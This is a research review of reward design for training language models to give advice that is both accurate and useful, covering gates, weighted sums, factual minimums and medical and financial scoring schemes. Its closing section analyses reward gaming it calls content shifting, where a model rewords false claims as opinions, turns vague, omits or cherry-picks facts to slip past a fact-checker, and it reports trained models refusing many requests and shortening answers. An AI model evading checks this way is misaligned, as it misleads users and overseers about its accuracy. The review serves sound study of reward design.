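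Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) come closer to covering advice in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, since 3,000 of their 13,000 training prompts ask for help with a decision. Their reward adds a score from a checklist for each prompt to a score for the answer as a whole. When a prompt sets exact requirements, such as a word limit, the reward also adds the result of a program that tests them.

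They keep the whole-answer score because separate checks can miss how the parts of an answer fit together. For example, an answer could list every relevant risk and then recommend something that ignores them. They also scale all the scores to between 0 and 1 before adding them, so that none dominates by accident. The trained models improved on tests of writing, chat and following instructions. But the reward doesn't check claims against outside evidence, and the team didn't test decisions separately.

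### An all-or-nothing gate

Chen, Asai and colleagues used the simplest kind of gate, which they call a binary retrieval-augmented reward. Before training, a program collects up to ten web pages for each prompt. When the model writes an answer, the program finds the eight most relevant passages in those pages. Another model, Qwen3-32B, then compares the whole answer with the passages. The reward is 0 if Qwen3-32B finds a contradiction and 1 if it doesn't. The method has no preference score, so only the drift penalty directly protects the rest of the answer.

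The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a model judges answers to a wide range of ordinary requests.

| Reward | False claims in long answers | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.9% | 54.7 |
| Share of supported claims (VeriScore) | 40.6% | 42.2 |
| Binary check of the whole answer | 37.5% | 53.9 |

In biographies, the binary reward cut false claims from about 21 to 5 per answer, while the number of true claims barely changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after). In a later re-run in *Only Say What You Know*, both rewards produced a clear gain on a Llama model but almost none on Qwen3-8B.

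The comparison with VeriScore is only limited evidence against weighted sums. The VeriScore reward that Chen, Asai and colleagues describe is the share of supported claims, with no term for relevance or preference. It therefore corresponds to the precision-only version that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had also found to make answers less helpful. The result shows that a binary check can preserve quality better than precision alone, but not that a binary check beats a sum with a preference term.

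The researchers also partly protected quality outside the reward, with a rule to stop training if a model's score fell by more than 10% on any of ten general benchmarks, including AlpacaEval. Through AlpacaEval, a preference score therefore helped determine when training ended.

### How a gate changes the length of answers

A reward that ignores quality can still preserve it, thanks to the drift penalty. For the objective given earlier (the average reward minus β times the divergence), the ideal trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to

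starting probability × e^(reward ÷ β)

All passing answers have the same reward, so their probabilities stay in the same proportions as before training. If the starting model gave clear recommendations more often than vague ones among these answers, the ideal trained model does too.

Short answers pass more often. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of passing, an answer with three claims passes 73% of the time, and an answer with 23 claims passes only 9% of the time. Suppose the starting model writes short answers 5% of the time and long ones the rest of the time. Short answers then make up 30% of those that pass, so the ideal trained model writes them six times as often as the starting model did.

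Training can go much further than this. When Chen, Asai and colleagues set β to 0.001 in one set of tests, the model learned to write very short, uninformative answers, and its AlpacaEval score fell. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this. Their main run with Qwen3-8B used 0.001 without this problem, so the safe value presumably depends on the model. The formula doesn't predict such a large difference between two small values of β, which suggests it is only a rough guide to what GRPO does in practice.

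The wording of the check also matters, because a check that looks only for contradictions gives the full reward to "It depends on your circumstances" and "I don't know". Both replies are of little use to someone asking about a mortgage, but "I don't know" is often the right reply to an obscure trivia question. After training, Qwen3-8B declined to answer 55% of one set of trivia questions, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22% to 40%.

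In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent uninformative answers by penalizing them. An answer scores 1 if the evidence supports all its claims and 0 otherwise, then loses up to 0.2 for formatting errors and up to 0.2 for giving little information. They used no drift penalty. After training, the share of Qwen3-4B's biographies with no unsupported claims rose from 5% to 44%, but the average number of claims fell from 16.6 to 8.0. The trained model also refused about 30% of the biography requests, and the researchers counted refusals as accurate.

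The penalty for lacking detail was probably too small, since an accurate answer with no extra detail earned 0.8, while a detailed answer with one error earned 0. The team tried two replacements. A reward for being more informative than the original model's answer hardly increased the number of claims. A reward for making as many claims as the original did increase it, but accuracy was lower than with either of the other methods.

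A gate also magnifies the verifier's mistakes. The generous verifier described earlier wrongly rejects 11% of true claims, so if it checked claims one by one, a completely accurate answer with 23 claims would pass only 7% of the time. Chen, Asai and colleagues reduce this problem by checking the whole answer at once and rejecting only contradictions.

Both choices seem to matter. Quality fell when the team kept the claim-by-claim check and gave a reward of 1 to any answer with at least half its claims supported. It also fell when they rewarded the share of claims without a contradiction, because the model added true but less relevant statements. When they replaced the yes-or-no verdict with a rating from 0 to 10, the model learned to write in styles that the verifier favored.

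### The gate and the sum compared

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compare these designs most directly in *From Refuse to Richness*, a follow-up by several of the researchers behind the low-information penalty. They trained the same models on the same prompts and changed only the reward. For each question, two language models each wrote a checklist of the points a good answer had to cover and some optional extras, and a third merged the lists. The factual term was 1 if the answer contained no unsupported or contradicted sentence and 0 otherwise. The preference term was 1 if the answer beat the original model's answer.

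| Reward for Qwen3-4B | Fully supported answers | Checklist coverage | Factual sentences per answer | Creative-writing wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 | 20.8% |
| Factual term only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 | 10.8% |
| Factual term, 0.1 × detail, 0.1 × preference | 30.8% | 41.8% | 19.9 | 20.6% |
| 0.5 × factual, 0.5 × checklist | 25.8% | 48.0% | 23.0 | 18.0% |
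| 0.5 × factual, 0.4 × checklist, 0.1 × preference | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 | 29.2% |
| Checklist only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 | 37.6% |

The factual term alone nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers, but the answers covered less of what the questions asked for. It also halved the model's win rate in creative writing, where there was little to fact-check. Coverage fell more on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, from 36.4% to 16.3%, and its answers shrank from 19.4 factual sentences to 8.6.

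This gate was stricter than the binary reward of Chen, Asai and colleagues because it required support for every factual sentence, and true but little-known claims often lack support. That may be why it did more harm.

The sum of all three scores was the only reward that improved on both original models in accuracy, coverage and creative writing. It still used the all-or-nothing factual term, but an answer with an error could earn up to 0.5 from the other two, so the model could still benefit from covering more of the question when it was unsure of a detail. Accuracy was lower than under the factual term alone, with 27.3% of answers fully supported compared with 41.2%.

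The third row adapts the reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, but it replaces their gradual precision score with the all-or-nothing term, so it isn't a test of the original reward. The coverage figures may also make the checklist rewards look slightly better than they are, because a Gemini model helped both write the checklists and grade the final answers.

### A preference score with a factual minimum

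It is hard to choose the weights in a sum because few people could say how many false claims a clearer recommendation is worth. A minimum such as "at least 95% of claims should be true" is easier to discuss and defend. With a minimum of m, the designer's aim is to

maximize the average preference score, subject to: average factual score ≥ m

The standard method, Lagrangian relaxation, turns this condition into a price, k. The reward becomes

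preference score + k × (factual score − m)

and the training program adjusts k as it goes. It raises k while the average factual score is below m, and lowers it toward zero while the average is above m. If k stays fixed, the term k × m is the same for every answer and cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's average. What remains is an ordinary weighted sum. *Self-Compression of Chain-of-Thought via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the same equivalence for a reward that balances accuracy against the length of a model's reasoning. So the practical difference between the two designs is that the designer chooses the weight in a sum, while the program searches for it when there is a minimum.

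Researchers have developed this approach mainly for safety, with a model that scores harm in place of the fact-checker. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) criticizes using a penalty weight that changes during training, because this guarantees the limit only on average, and using that guarantee would require averaging the parameters of a large model, which nobody can do. The paper proposes a fixed penalty that applies only when the model breaks the limit. For facts, that would mean subtracting k × max(0, m − average factual score), with k large enough that breaking the limit never increases the total reward.

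A designer can also test a minimum factual score without training the model. One version of the method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) samples several answers, subtracts k times the harm score from each answer's reward, and keeps the answer with the highest result. It performed almost as well as methods that retrain the model. Adapting it to a factual score would show how much helpfulness answers to real advice questions lose under a given minimum.

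An average can hide bad answers. If nine answers are fully accurate and half the claims in a tenth are false, the average precision is still 0.95. Applying the minimum precision to each answer prevents this, but then one wrong verdict can decide whether an answer passes. If a mortgage answer makes four true claims and the checker wrongly rejects one, its measured precision falls to 0.75.

The designer also has to set the minimum in terms of the verifier's scores. The generous verifier accepts 89% of true claims, so even perfect answers average only 0.89 on the factual score. If the minimum is 0.95, the program will keep raising k until the preference score hardly counts. To require a true precision of 0.95, the designer should set the minimum at 0.86 for that verifier and at 0.70 for the strict one, which rejects 27% of true claims.

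### Choosing a rule

Routing makes sense as a first step because it avoids running searches on prompts with nothing to check and keeps the fact-checker from scoring stories and jokes. The classifier should have a third label for mixed tasks, so that questions like the mortgage one go to a rule that uses both scores.

For those questions, the evidence best supports a weighted sum. One wrong verdict removes only part of an answer's reward, and the experiments above show that a modest preference or checklist term can prevent much of the damage from using a factual score alone. Designers can choose the weights by writing pairs of answers that differ in a known way, such as a clear recommendation with one false figure and a vague one with none, and checking that the better answer scores higher. They should test both short and long answers, because the relative effect of the two scores can change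 with length.

A gate suits the few claims that can make advice dangerous or useless if wrong, such as whether two medicines interact, provided the verifier rarely rejects true ones. If the gate applies only to these claims, the model can still include other details it is less sure of. Some scoring schemes for medical advice get a similar effect from penalties and score caps.

A factual minimum is the best choice when someone has to justify a particular standard of accuracy, for example because a company has promised one to its customers. It requires knowing more about the verifier's errors than the other rules do, and it gives the model no reason to exceed the standard. None of the four rules stops a model from rewording a false claim as an opinion, so the preference judge also needs to see the text that the extractor left out.

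A designer can also combine these rules. For the mortgage question, the reward could be a weighted sum with a gate on two claims: the current mortgage rate and whether the loan charges a fee for early repayment. S5 would then reduce the answer's reward to zero, however persuasive the rest was, while a wrong figure for past stock returns would only lower its precision.

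## Scoring schemes built for medical and financial answers

Several research groups have built complete scoring schemes for the questions people ask about money and health. They had to decide how heavily to penalize a false figure and who should judge the recommendation. Nearly all of these schemes are meant for comparing finished systems rather than for use as training rewards. None of the studies below reports training a model on its scores, so any weakness that a model could learn to exploit may not have shown up yet.

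### Criteria for questions without a reference answer

*AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) has 230 financial questions collected from real requests, 189 in Chinese and 41 in English. They range from looking up a single fact to valuing a whole company. It has no reference answers because many of the questions have several defensible conclusions. It tests agents, which are language models that can search the web and run calculations before they reply. Each answer comes with a trace, which records what those searches and tools returned.

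A language model writes a list of criteria for each question before any system has answered it. The positive criteria are worth 100 points in total: 20 for completing the task, 35 for explanation and reasoning, 30 for evidence and accuracy, and 15 for scope and applicability. The criteria in each group share its points equally, so ten criteria about reasoning carry no more total weight than five. Each negative criterion describes a particular error and carries a penalty.

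### Backed by the trace, or true

The criteria don't establish whether the figures in an answer are right, so a program extracts the factual claims, leaving out forecasts, opinions and recommendations. An auditing agent checks whether the trace supports each claim. It also decides whether the claim is true, searching for more evidence if necessary. Together, the two checks have four possible outcomes.

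| Outcome | Backed by the trace? | Is it true? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Yes | Any verdict | Inflation averaged about 3% from 1915 to 1970 (the agent's source was wrong; it was about 2.5%) |
| Verified but ungrounded | No | Yes | A correct definition of the cost of capital |
| Unverified | No | Evidence doesn't settle it | Core property assets yield 5–5.5% when interest rates are high |
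| Hallucinated | No | No | A company's shares are up 16.6% this year (they had fallen about 17%) |

"Hallucinated" has a narrower meaning here than usual because it excludes errors that an agent copied from a source, though those errors can still lower the answer's score. The two checks also prevent many false alarms. If the audit had labeled every claim unsupported by the trace a hallucination, between 43% and 91% of those labels would have been wrong, depending on the system.

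On a mixed task, whether a fact is true matters more to the user than whether the model looked it up. But a reward that also checks the trace could help teach the model to search before answering, especially for figures that change.

Under the date rules, words such as "latest" refer to the moment when the agent wrote its answer, not when the user first asked. The auditor would therefore compare S5 ("Mortgage rates are now below 5%") with rates on the day of the answer. If a claim names a period, only evidence about that period can refute it.

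The audit only takes points away, so an unverified claim scores as well as a true one. That is reasonable for an evaluation, but in training it would reward claims that nobody can check, just as counting "not enough evidence" as right would. In two of the systems tested, about a quarter of claims were unverified, perhaps partly because the systems' traces were incomplete.

### Penalties and caps

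Each error has a severity, which sets its penalty and sometimes a maximum score for the whole answer.

| Severity | Penalty | Maximum score | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 3 | None | Doesn't weaken what the user asked for |
| Major | 12 | None | Weakens an important fact, explanation or comparison |
| Critical | 25 | 60 | Reverses the main conclusion or breaks a key calculation |
| Fundamental | 80 | 20 | Turns the question's central concept upside down |

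Suppose an answer earns 92 points from the positive criteria. With one major error, it scores 80. With one critical error, it would score 67, but the cap lowers that to 60. In a real case, an answer about an exchange-traded fund earned 92.5 points but attributed the fund's fee to active stock selection, although the fund tracks an index. This counted as a major error in the audit, and the score fell to 80.5.

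Errors with the same cause share one penalty. If the mortgage answer used its false rate to calculate a false saving from refinancing, the scheme would penalize only the more serious of the two errors. It also reduces the penalty by any points the answer has already lost for the same error under the positive criteria.

The cap could cause problems in training. An answer with one critical error scores 60 whether its positive criteria earned 85 points or 100, so GRPO would not distinguish between two such answers. The cap can also shrink the penalty for further errors. Adding a major error to the answer with 92 points and a critical error lowers its score from 60 to 55, a loss of 5 points instead of 12.

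### What the audit changed

Zhou and colleagues tested 18 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. When scored on the criteria alone, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash running in Pi came first. The audit lowered its average score by 7.58 points and moved it to fourth. GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex CLI lost 0.27 points and rose from fifth to first, with a score of 89.20.

The DeepSeek system made about 127 claims per answer. Only 0.62% of the claims were hallucinated, but 41.7% of the answers contained at least one hallucination. A reward based on factual precision would barely reflect this, because precision would be about 0.98 even if every unverified claim counted as wrong. Deducting points for each error, and more for serious ones, lets a single damaging mistake noticeably lower a long answer's score.

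Two financial experts checked each sample of the automated verdicts without knowing which system had written the answers. A third expert settled their disagreements.

| Verdict | Evaluator agreed with the experts' final label | Experts agreed with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Does the trace back the claim? | 92.3% | 93.1% |
| Is the claim true? | 91.6% | 90.3% |
| Does the answer meet a positive criterion? | 87.1% | 86.4% |
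| Does the answer trigger a negative criterion? | 84.8% | 85.4% |

The experts agreed more readily about individual claims than about the criteria. Theerthala's judges did not agree more readily about accuracy, but their definition of accuracy also covered harmful guidance. Asking a narrow question about one claim seems to remove some of that ambiguity.

The experts also compared pairs of answers. When the audit reversed the ranking of two answers, the experts preferred the new ranking in 66.1% of cases and the old one in 19.9%. A simpler rule that deducted 8 points for every hallucinated claim matched their preference in only 54.7% of these pairs. This is good evidence for grading errors by severity.

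The audit would need to be much faster to be used in training, since the auditing agent had a budget of 30 minutes per question when checking one system's answers.

### Which criteria are factual

One of the questions is whether Nvidia's share price can keep rising if its price-to-earnings ratio (PE) doesn't. The PE is the share price divided by earnings per share. The scheme has 23 positive criteria and 8 negative ones for this question, including these six.

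| Criterion | Points | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Defines PE correctly | 5 | A fact |
| Explains that the price can rise with a steady PE if earnings grow | 5 | A fact that follows from the definition |
| Gives the date and basis of any Nvidia PE it cites | 4.3 | Whether the reader can check the figure |
| Answers the user's question directly | 5 | Usefulness |
| Names factors such as competition and regulation that could change the result | 3 | Which considerations matter |
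| Promises that the price will rise | −25, with a cap of 60 | Overconfidence |

Most of the "evidence and accuracy" criteria for this question check whether the answer gives dates, units and assumptions, and whether it separates forecasts from facts. An answer could meet nearly all of them with the wrong figures, and only the audit would catch the mistake.

Many of the other criteria test whether the answer includes a particular true statement. A grader can check this by reading the answer, but deciding that the statement deserves 5 points is a judgment about what the user needs.

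They also restrict what an agent may recommend. In one case, Kimi K3 compared two funds for investing in gold and advised most individual investors to put 70–80% of the money in one and 20–30% in the other. The audit found no hallucinations among the answer's 68 claims. But such a specific split triggered a critical penalty that reduced a positive score of 89.89 to 60, presumably because the right split depends on the investor. A cautious regulator might approve, but a model trained on the scheme could learn to avoid specific recommendations altogether. For the mortgage question, it would be better to penalize a recommendation only if it leaves out the conditions it depends on.

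### Following the advice over time

Good advice should also lead to good decisions. In *SHIJIANBENCH*, Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) simulated investors holding Chinese mutual funds between 2021 and 2026. They ran each investor through the same market history with and without an advisor to consult, and compared the results.

The scheme gives an advisor a total of zero if it breaks the compliance rules. These rules forbid promises of guaranteed returns, understated risks, fabrication and recommendations that conflict with the investor's constraints, so they include both factual and evaluative tests. If the advisor complies, the total is a weighted sum of three scores: how the investor fared, the value to the business offering the advice, and the quality of the advice, which GPT-4o judges for accuracy and personalization. The published totals fit weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

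| Advisor | Investor outcomes | Business value | Quality of advice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral information only | 60.99 | 48.67 | 15.37 | 53.96 |
| Fixed rules using the investor's profile | 64.85 | 50.34 | 56.28 | 61.09 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 64.09 | 50.23 | 80.98 | 63.01 |

DeepSeek V4's advice scored much higher for quality than the fixed rules did, but the simulated investors did slightly worse with it. A preference judge who reads only the answer would miss that worse result. However, the investors were language models calibrated to match the overall behavior of 7,199 real users, and real people might respond differently.

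Every advisor passed the gate, so the results don't show how well the gate works. The judge may also be too unreliable for a rule that can erase the whole score. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, human annotators agreed with one another about compliance at 0.98, while GPT-4o agreed with their final ratings at 0.80. The business term needs even more care, because in a training reward it could teach a model to give advice that benefits the seller.

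### Criteria written by physicians

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a widely used scheme for scoring medical answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create its 5,000 conversations and about 48,000 criteria. GPT-4.1 checks which criteria an answer meets. The criteria cover accuracy, completeness, communication, use of context and following instructions, so a single score combines facts and judgments.

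*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench criteria to grade 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. About 70% of the 41,180 criteria described content the overview should include, and the rest described content to avoid. One analysis tried to separate facts from recommendations by keeping only the criteria for accuracy and completeness, then removing those about seeking medical care. That left 247 overviews with no criteria. Telling someone to see a doctor is a recommendation, but it had made up most or all of the accuracy and completeness criteria for those questions.

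In April 2026, OpenAI introduced HealthBench Professional, a harder version for clinicians' work. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and answers lose 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Becker's reported in *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* that, in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 in a version of ChatGPT for clinicians. Physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 60.5, according to the model-comparison site LLM Reference, which warns that Anthropic's published scores on the test are not comparable.

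Part of the gap between physicians and models may come from length. *WHBench* (2026), a benchmark on women's health, collected answers from medical experts that averaged 94 words, while models typically write 200 to 500. A short answer can cover fewer of the required points, and a length penalty that starts at 2,000 characters doesn't correct for that.

*WHBench* gives an answer 6 points for passing one of its safety criteria and subtracts 5 for failing it, but subtracts only 1 for a formatting failure. If a designer used this score as a reward with GRPO, the 11-point gap between passing and failing would matter, but not whether the score for failing is negative.

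Difficult criteria can also fail to guide training, because a criterion cancels out if every answer in a GRPO group fails it. In *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models*, Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026) tested three leading models on five deliberately hard clinical cases with 184 weighted criteria. The models met 80–90% of the least important criteria but only 32–42% of the critical ones, and all three failed the same 55 of the 108 critical criteria. A model trained on this scheme might therefore learn little at first from roughly half of the criteria that the clinicians considered most important. It would be sensible to start with supervised examples that meet those criteria.

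### Claims backed by guideline quotations

A medical answer can also provide its own evidence. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, gave fourteen models sections from four US guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. The models answered 222 clinical questions and had instructions to attach a word-for-word quotation to every clinical claim. The researchers then evaluated the answers in four steps:

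1. A language model picks out the sentences that contain a checkable claim.
2. A program checks that each of those sentences has a citation.
3. A program checks that the quotation appears in the cited section, allowing small differences in formatting and omissions marked by an ellipsis.
4. A language model that sees only the question, the claim and its quotations decides how much of the claim they support.

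Each figure below is a share of all sentences with claims. For the last column, the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations.

| Model | Has a verbatim quotation | At least partly supported | Fully supported | Fully supported after the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 97.7% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 47.0% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

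Claude Opus 5 nearly always quoted the guidelines correctly, but its quotations often supported only part of the claim. Most of the missing support was in sections it had already read. A low score therefore doesn't mean the claims were false, and rewarding full support would mainly teach a model to choose better quotations.

Steps 2 and 3 are attractive for training because exact rules take little compute and are hard to exploit. The drawback of step 4 is that the easiest claim to support is one that repeats the guideline. A doctor's judgment is most useful in sentences that apply the guideline to a particular patient, but these often go beyond what any quotation supports. Quotations can show whether a guideline recommends a treatment, but a preference judge still has to assess whether the treatment suits the patient.

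### Checking facts while the tone changes

Another way to separate the parts is to hold the facts fixed and change only the tone. Luo, Harandizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Collaboration*, had language models rewrite 163 doctors' replies to prostate cancer patients to make them more empathetic. They extracted the medical facts from each original and edited reply, leaving out expressions of sympathy, and measured recall, the share of the original facts that the edit keeps, and precision, the share of facts in the edit that the original supports.

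The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a recall of 0.92 and a precision of 0.91. Three smaller models kept only 78–80% of the original facts, and 21–25% of the facts in their edits had no basis in the doctor's reply. They added the most unsupported material to short replies, apparently because they treated them as incomplete.

The researchers then asked Gemini for more empathy. Recall stayed about the same, but precision fell.

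| Empathy requested | Precision | Facts in the edit for each original fact |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.91 | 1.45 |
| High | 0.80 | 2.24 |
| Extreme | 0.78 | 2.41 |

A preference judge that favors warmth could therefore reward invented medical content, even if nobody intended it to. On a small set of general medical questions, the rankings for empathy and factual agreement with the doctor were exact opposites. Replies that Gemini wrote from scratch ranked first for empathy and last for agreement, and the doctors' own replies ranked last for empathy. Low agreement doesn't necessarily mean a reply was wrong, because a fact the doctor didn't mention may still be true.

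Two urologists also reviewed 163 edits by Llama 3.1, one of the smaller models, and found potential problems in 32. More than half of these added to the recommendations, with 13 suggesting follow-up care that wasn't requested and four giving other unnecessary advice. Another 11 contained inaccuracies or unfounded assumptions about the patient, and the remaining four gave false reassurance or caused needless worry. The automated check caught 91% of the problems overall but only half of the cases of false reassurance, though there were very few of those. An extractor that classifies "You have nothing to worry about" as sympathy will miss the medical claim it partly makes.

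This method could provide a useful reward wherever a trusted reply already exists. The factual score would come from comparing the edit with that reply, and the preference score would cover only the wording. For a new question about a mortgage or an illness, someone would first have to write a trusted reply.

### What readers reward in financial advice

Preference scores for financial advice have a similar weakness. In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) showed 285 US adults advice on eight financial decisions, such as whether to pay off debt or how to build emergency savings. They wrote each piece of advice in three styles: a neutral AI assistant, a professional financial planner and a member of an online community. They kept the recommendation, figures and main reasoning the same. Some participants saw the matching source label, some saw a wrong one, and some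 saw none.

When participants compared all three versions of one piece of advice, 47.4% ranked the planner's style first, 29.1% the online community's, and 23.5% the AI assistant's. Among those who saw no labels, 47.8% still chose the planner's style. Participants also rated this style clearer than the AI style, less likely to cause harm, and more likely to come from a knowledgeable source. A label naming an expert separately raised ratings of the source's knowledge. Only 7% of participants said the displayed source had influenced their ranking.

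A reward model trained on such choices would score professional-sounding advice higher than other advice with the same facts and recommendation. If four mortgage answers agree on the substance, GRPO could push the model being trained toward the tone of a financial planner without improving its judgment.

The preference may have been partly about substance. The planner's style set out trade-offs and longer-term consequences more explicitly, which can help someone decide. For five of the eight decisions, independent annotators also found potentially important extra information in at least one version of the advice, mostly in the online-community style. A designer could have a model rewrite all the answers in one plain style before the judge compares them, but should keep the trade-offs and check that the rewriting hasn't added or removed any claims. *Trustworthy FinAInce* also suggests an inexpensive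 way to test a preference judge, by giving it the same advice in several styles and measuring how much its score changes.

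## How models move content out of the checked part

A model can raise its factual score by getting more facts right or by writing fewer sentences that could fail the check. In content shifting, the model does the second by moving or rewording content so that it falls in the part of the answer that gets less checking. Economists analyzed a similar problem among workers decades ago.

### Pay for measurable work

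*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics expected them to focus on the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, and thought a fixed salary would be better.

In the economists' model, a worker divides effort between a task that the employer can measure and one that the employer can't. Suppose each extra hour of measured work leads the worker to do d fewer hours of unmeasured work. If the measurement is accurate, the best rate of pay for measured work is

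B₁ − d × B₂

where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of one more hour of measured and unmeasured work. If an hour on tested skills is worth $10, an hour on creative thinking is worth $15 and d is 0.4, the best rate is $4. If d is 1, the rate is −$5, so the school should pay teachers to spend less time on the test. But if teaching one skill makes the other easier to teach, d is negative. At −0.4, the best rate is $16, more than the measured work is worth by itself.

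Sometimes the best contract has no incentive pay. A homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time, but not how carefully the builder works. If careless work is worthless and the builder can freely shift effort between care and speed, any bonus for speed will make the builder stop working carefully. A flat fee is better, provided the builder will do some careful work without a bonus.

### How far the analogy holds for training

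*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* applied this model to AI rewards in 2018, using the example of a self-driving car. A designer can reward the car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but rewarding it for accommodating other drivers is hard. In financial advice, factual precision is like the test score, and the soundness of the recommendation is like creative thinking. The drift penalty plays a role similar to a teacher's willingness to teach well without a bonus, because it preserves some good habits that the reward ignores.

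Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, turn the analogy into a theorem. Each quality of an answer has a weight w, which is how much the designer cares about it, and a weight r in the reward, which is zero if the reward doesn't cover it. A number λ between 0 and 1 measures how far the reward drives the model's behavior. The model then acts as if each quality had the weight

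λ × r + (1 − λ) × w

If λ is 0.5 and every w is 1, accuracy with a reward weight of 1 keeps its full weight, while a quality the reward leaves out has a weight of only 0.5. Because the model's resources are limited, it puts less effort into the omitted quality than the designer would choose.

Wang and Huang call this unavoidable under any realistic evaluation, but their proof assumes that effort on one quality does not improve the others. They accept that the effect is weaker when qualities are linked. A model that learns to work out the current mortgage rate before it writes will probably also give a better recommendation. In the 1991 model, that would make d negative, and the designer should reward facts more strongly.

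A more important difference between training and employment is that a model can move a claim out of the measured work with a few words rather than hours of effort, because its wording determines which sentences the extractor picks up. A teacher can't turn a wrong answer on an arithmetic test into creative writing, so the boundary between measured and unmeasured work is fixed. The closest case in Holmstrom and Milgrom is the worker who manipulates accounting figures. Wang and Huang conjecture, without a full proof, that sufficiently capable systems will put effort into making their outputs harder to evaluate, but rewording a sentence doesn't require much capability.

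### What rewording is worth

The mortgage answer shows how large the incentive can be. Suppose the rate on new mortgages is 6.4%, so "Mortgage rates are now below 5%" (S5) is false, and the model replaces it with "Refinancing may be worth a look." An extractor that skips advice will ignore the new sentence. The table gives the precision term F/(T + 1) from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' reward and the result of Chen, Asai and colleagues' gate. The gate gives 1 unless the verifier finds a contradiction.

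| Version of S5 | F | T | F/(T + 1) | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The false rate | 3 | 4 | 0.60 | 0 |
| "Refinancing may be worth a look" | 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Nothing | 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 1 |
| The correct rate | 4 | 4 | 0.80 | 1 |

These figures are calculated from the formulas, not observed in a trained model. Rewording raises the precision term by 0.15. The preference term contributes at most 0.10, so the total reward rises even if the new wording turns a certain win against the reference answer into a certain loss. The advice has not improved, because refinancing from 6.5% to 6.4% would save very little, possibly less than the fees.

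Deleting the sentence gives the same precision as rewording it. But rewording it keeps a suggestion for the user, and if that suggestion makes the answer win a comparison it would otherwise have lost, rewording the sentence scores 0.10 more than deleting it.

Correcting the rate scores highest, but only if the model can find the right figure. If its best guess has a probability s of being supported, stating it gives an expected score of (3 + s)/5, which is higher than the reworded answer's 0.75 only when s is above 0.75. The incentive to reword is therefore strongest for facts that the model doesn't know well. Rewording may be temporary if the model sometimes gets the rate right. In a GRPO group with one of each version, the average score is 0.725, so training makes the reworded answer slightly more likely. In a later group with three reworded answers and one correct one, the average is 0.7625,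 so training makes the reworded answers less likely.

In a longer answer, each rewording adds less, but there are more claims to reword. In the earlier example with 30 supported claims out of 40, rewording all ten false ones adds 0.24.

Under the gate, rewording S5 gains the entire reward whether the model gives the correct rate or a vague suggestion. The drift penalty then determines how often each appears, because in theory it keeps passing answers in their original proportions. Suppose the starting model gives the false rate 60% of the time, the correct rate 20%, the vague suggestion 15% and nothing 5%, and the rest of the answer always passes. Once the false rate disappears, the other three shares rise to 50%, 37.5% and 12.5%, so vague suggestions become more common even though the gate doesn't favor them over corrections.

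### Five forms of content shifting

Rewording a fact as an opinion is one of several ways to avoid the check. Each can also be the right thing to write.

| Form | Example | Why it passes | When it is honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording as opinion | "Refinancing may be worth a look" | The extractor skips advice | The answer gives the facts behind the suggestion, or says they need checking |
| Vagueness | "Mortgage rates have moved a lot lately" | Almost any history of rates fits | A more exact figure would be a guess |
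| Unnamed experts | "Many experts favor refinancing now" | A search will find a few who do | The experts exist, and the answer describes how common their view is |
| Omission | The answer doesn't mention current rates | There is no claim to check | The missing fact wouldn't change the decision |
| Misleading selection | "Rates are lower than last year", without the current rate | The claim is true | The missing facts wouldn't change the impression |

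The wording alone often doesn't show whether a sentence is evasive. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a classification of deception by language models, calls omission strategic when the model withholds information that would undermine its objectives, and underconfidence strategic when it serves goals such as avoiding commitment or escaping accountability. But a model's purpose is hard to establish, and training can make evasive wording more common whether or not the model has such a purpose.

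An easier test is whether the wording matches the answers the model gives when asked directly. If someone asks for the current mortgage rate twenty times and the answers range from 4% to 7%, "rates have moved a lot lately" is reasonable caution. If the model gives the correct rate, 6.4%, every time, the vague sentence leaves out a figure the user needs. If it gives 4.8% every time, the verifier would have caught the error had the response included that figure.

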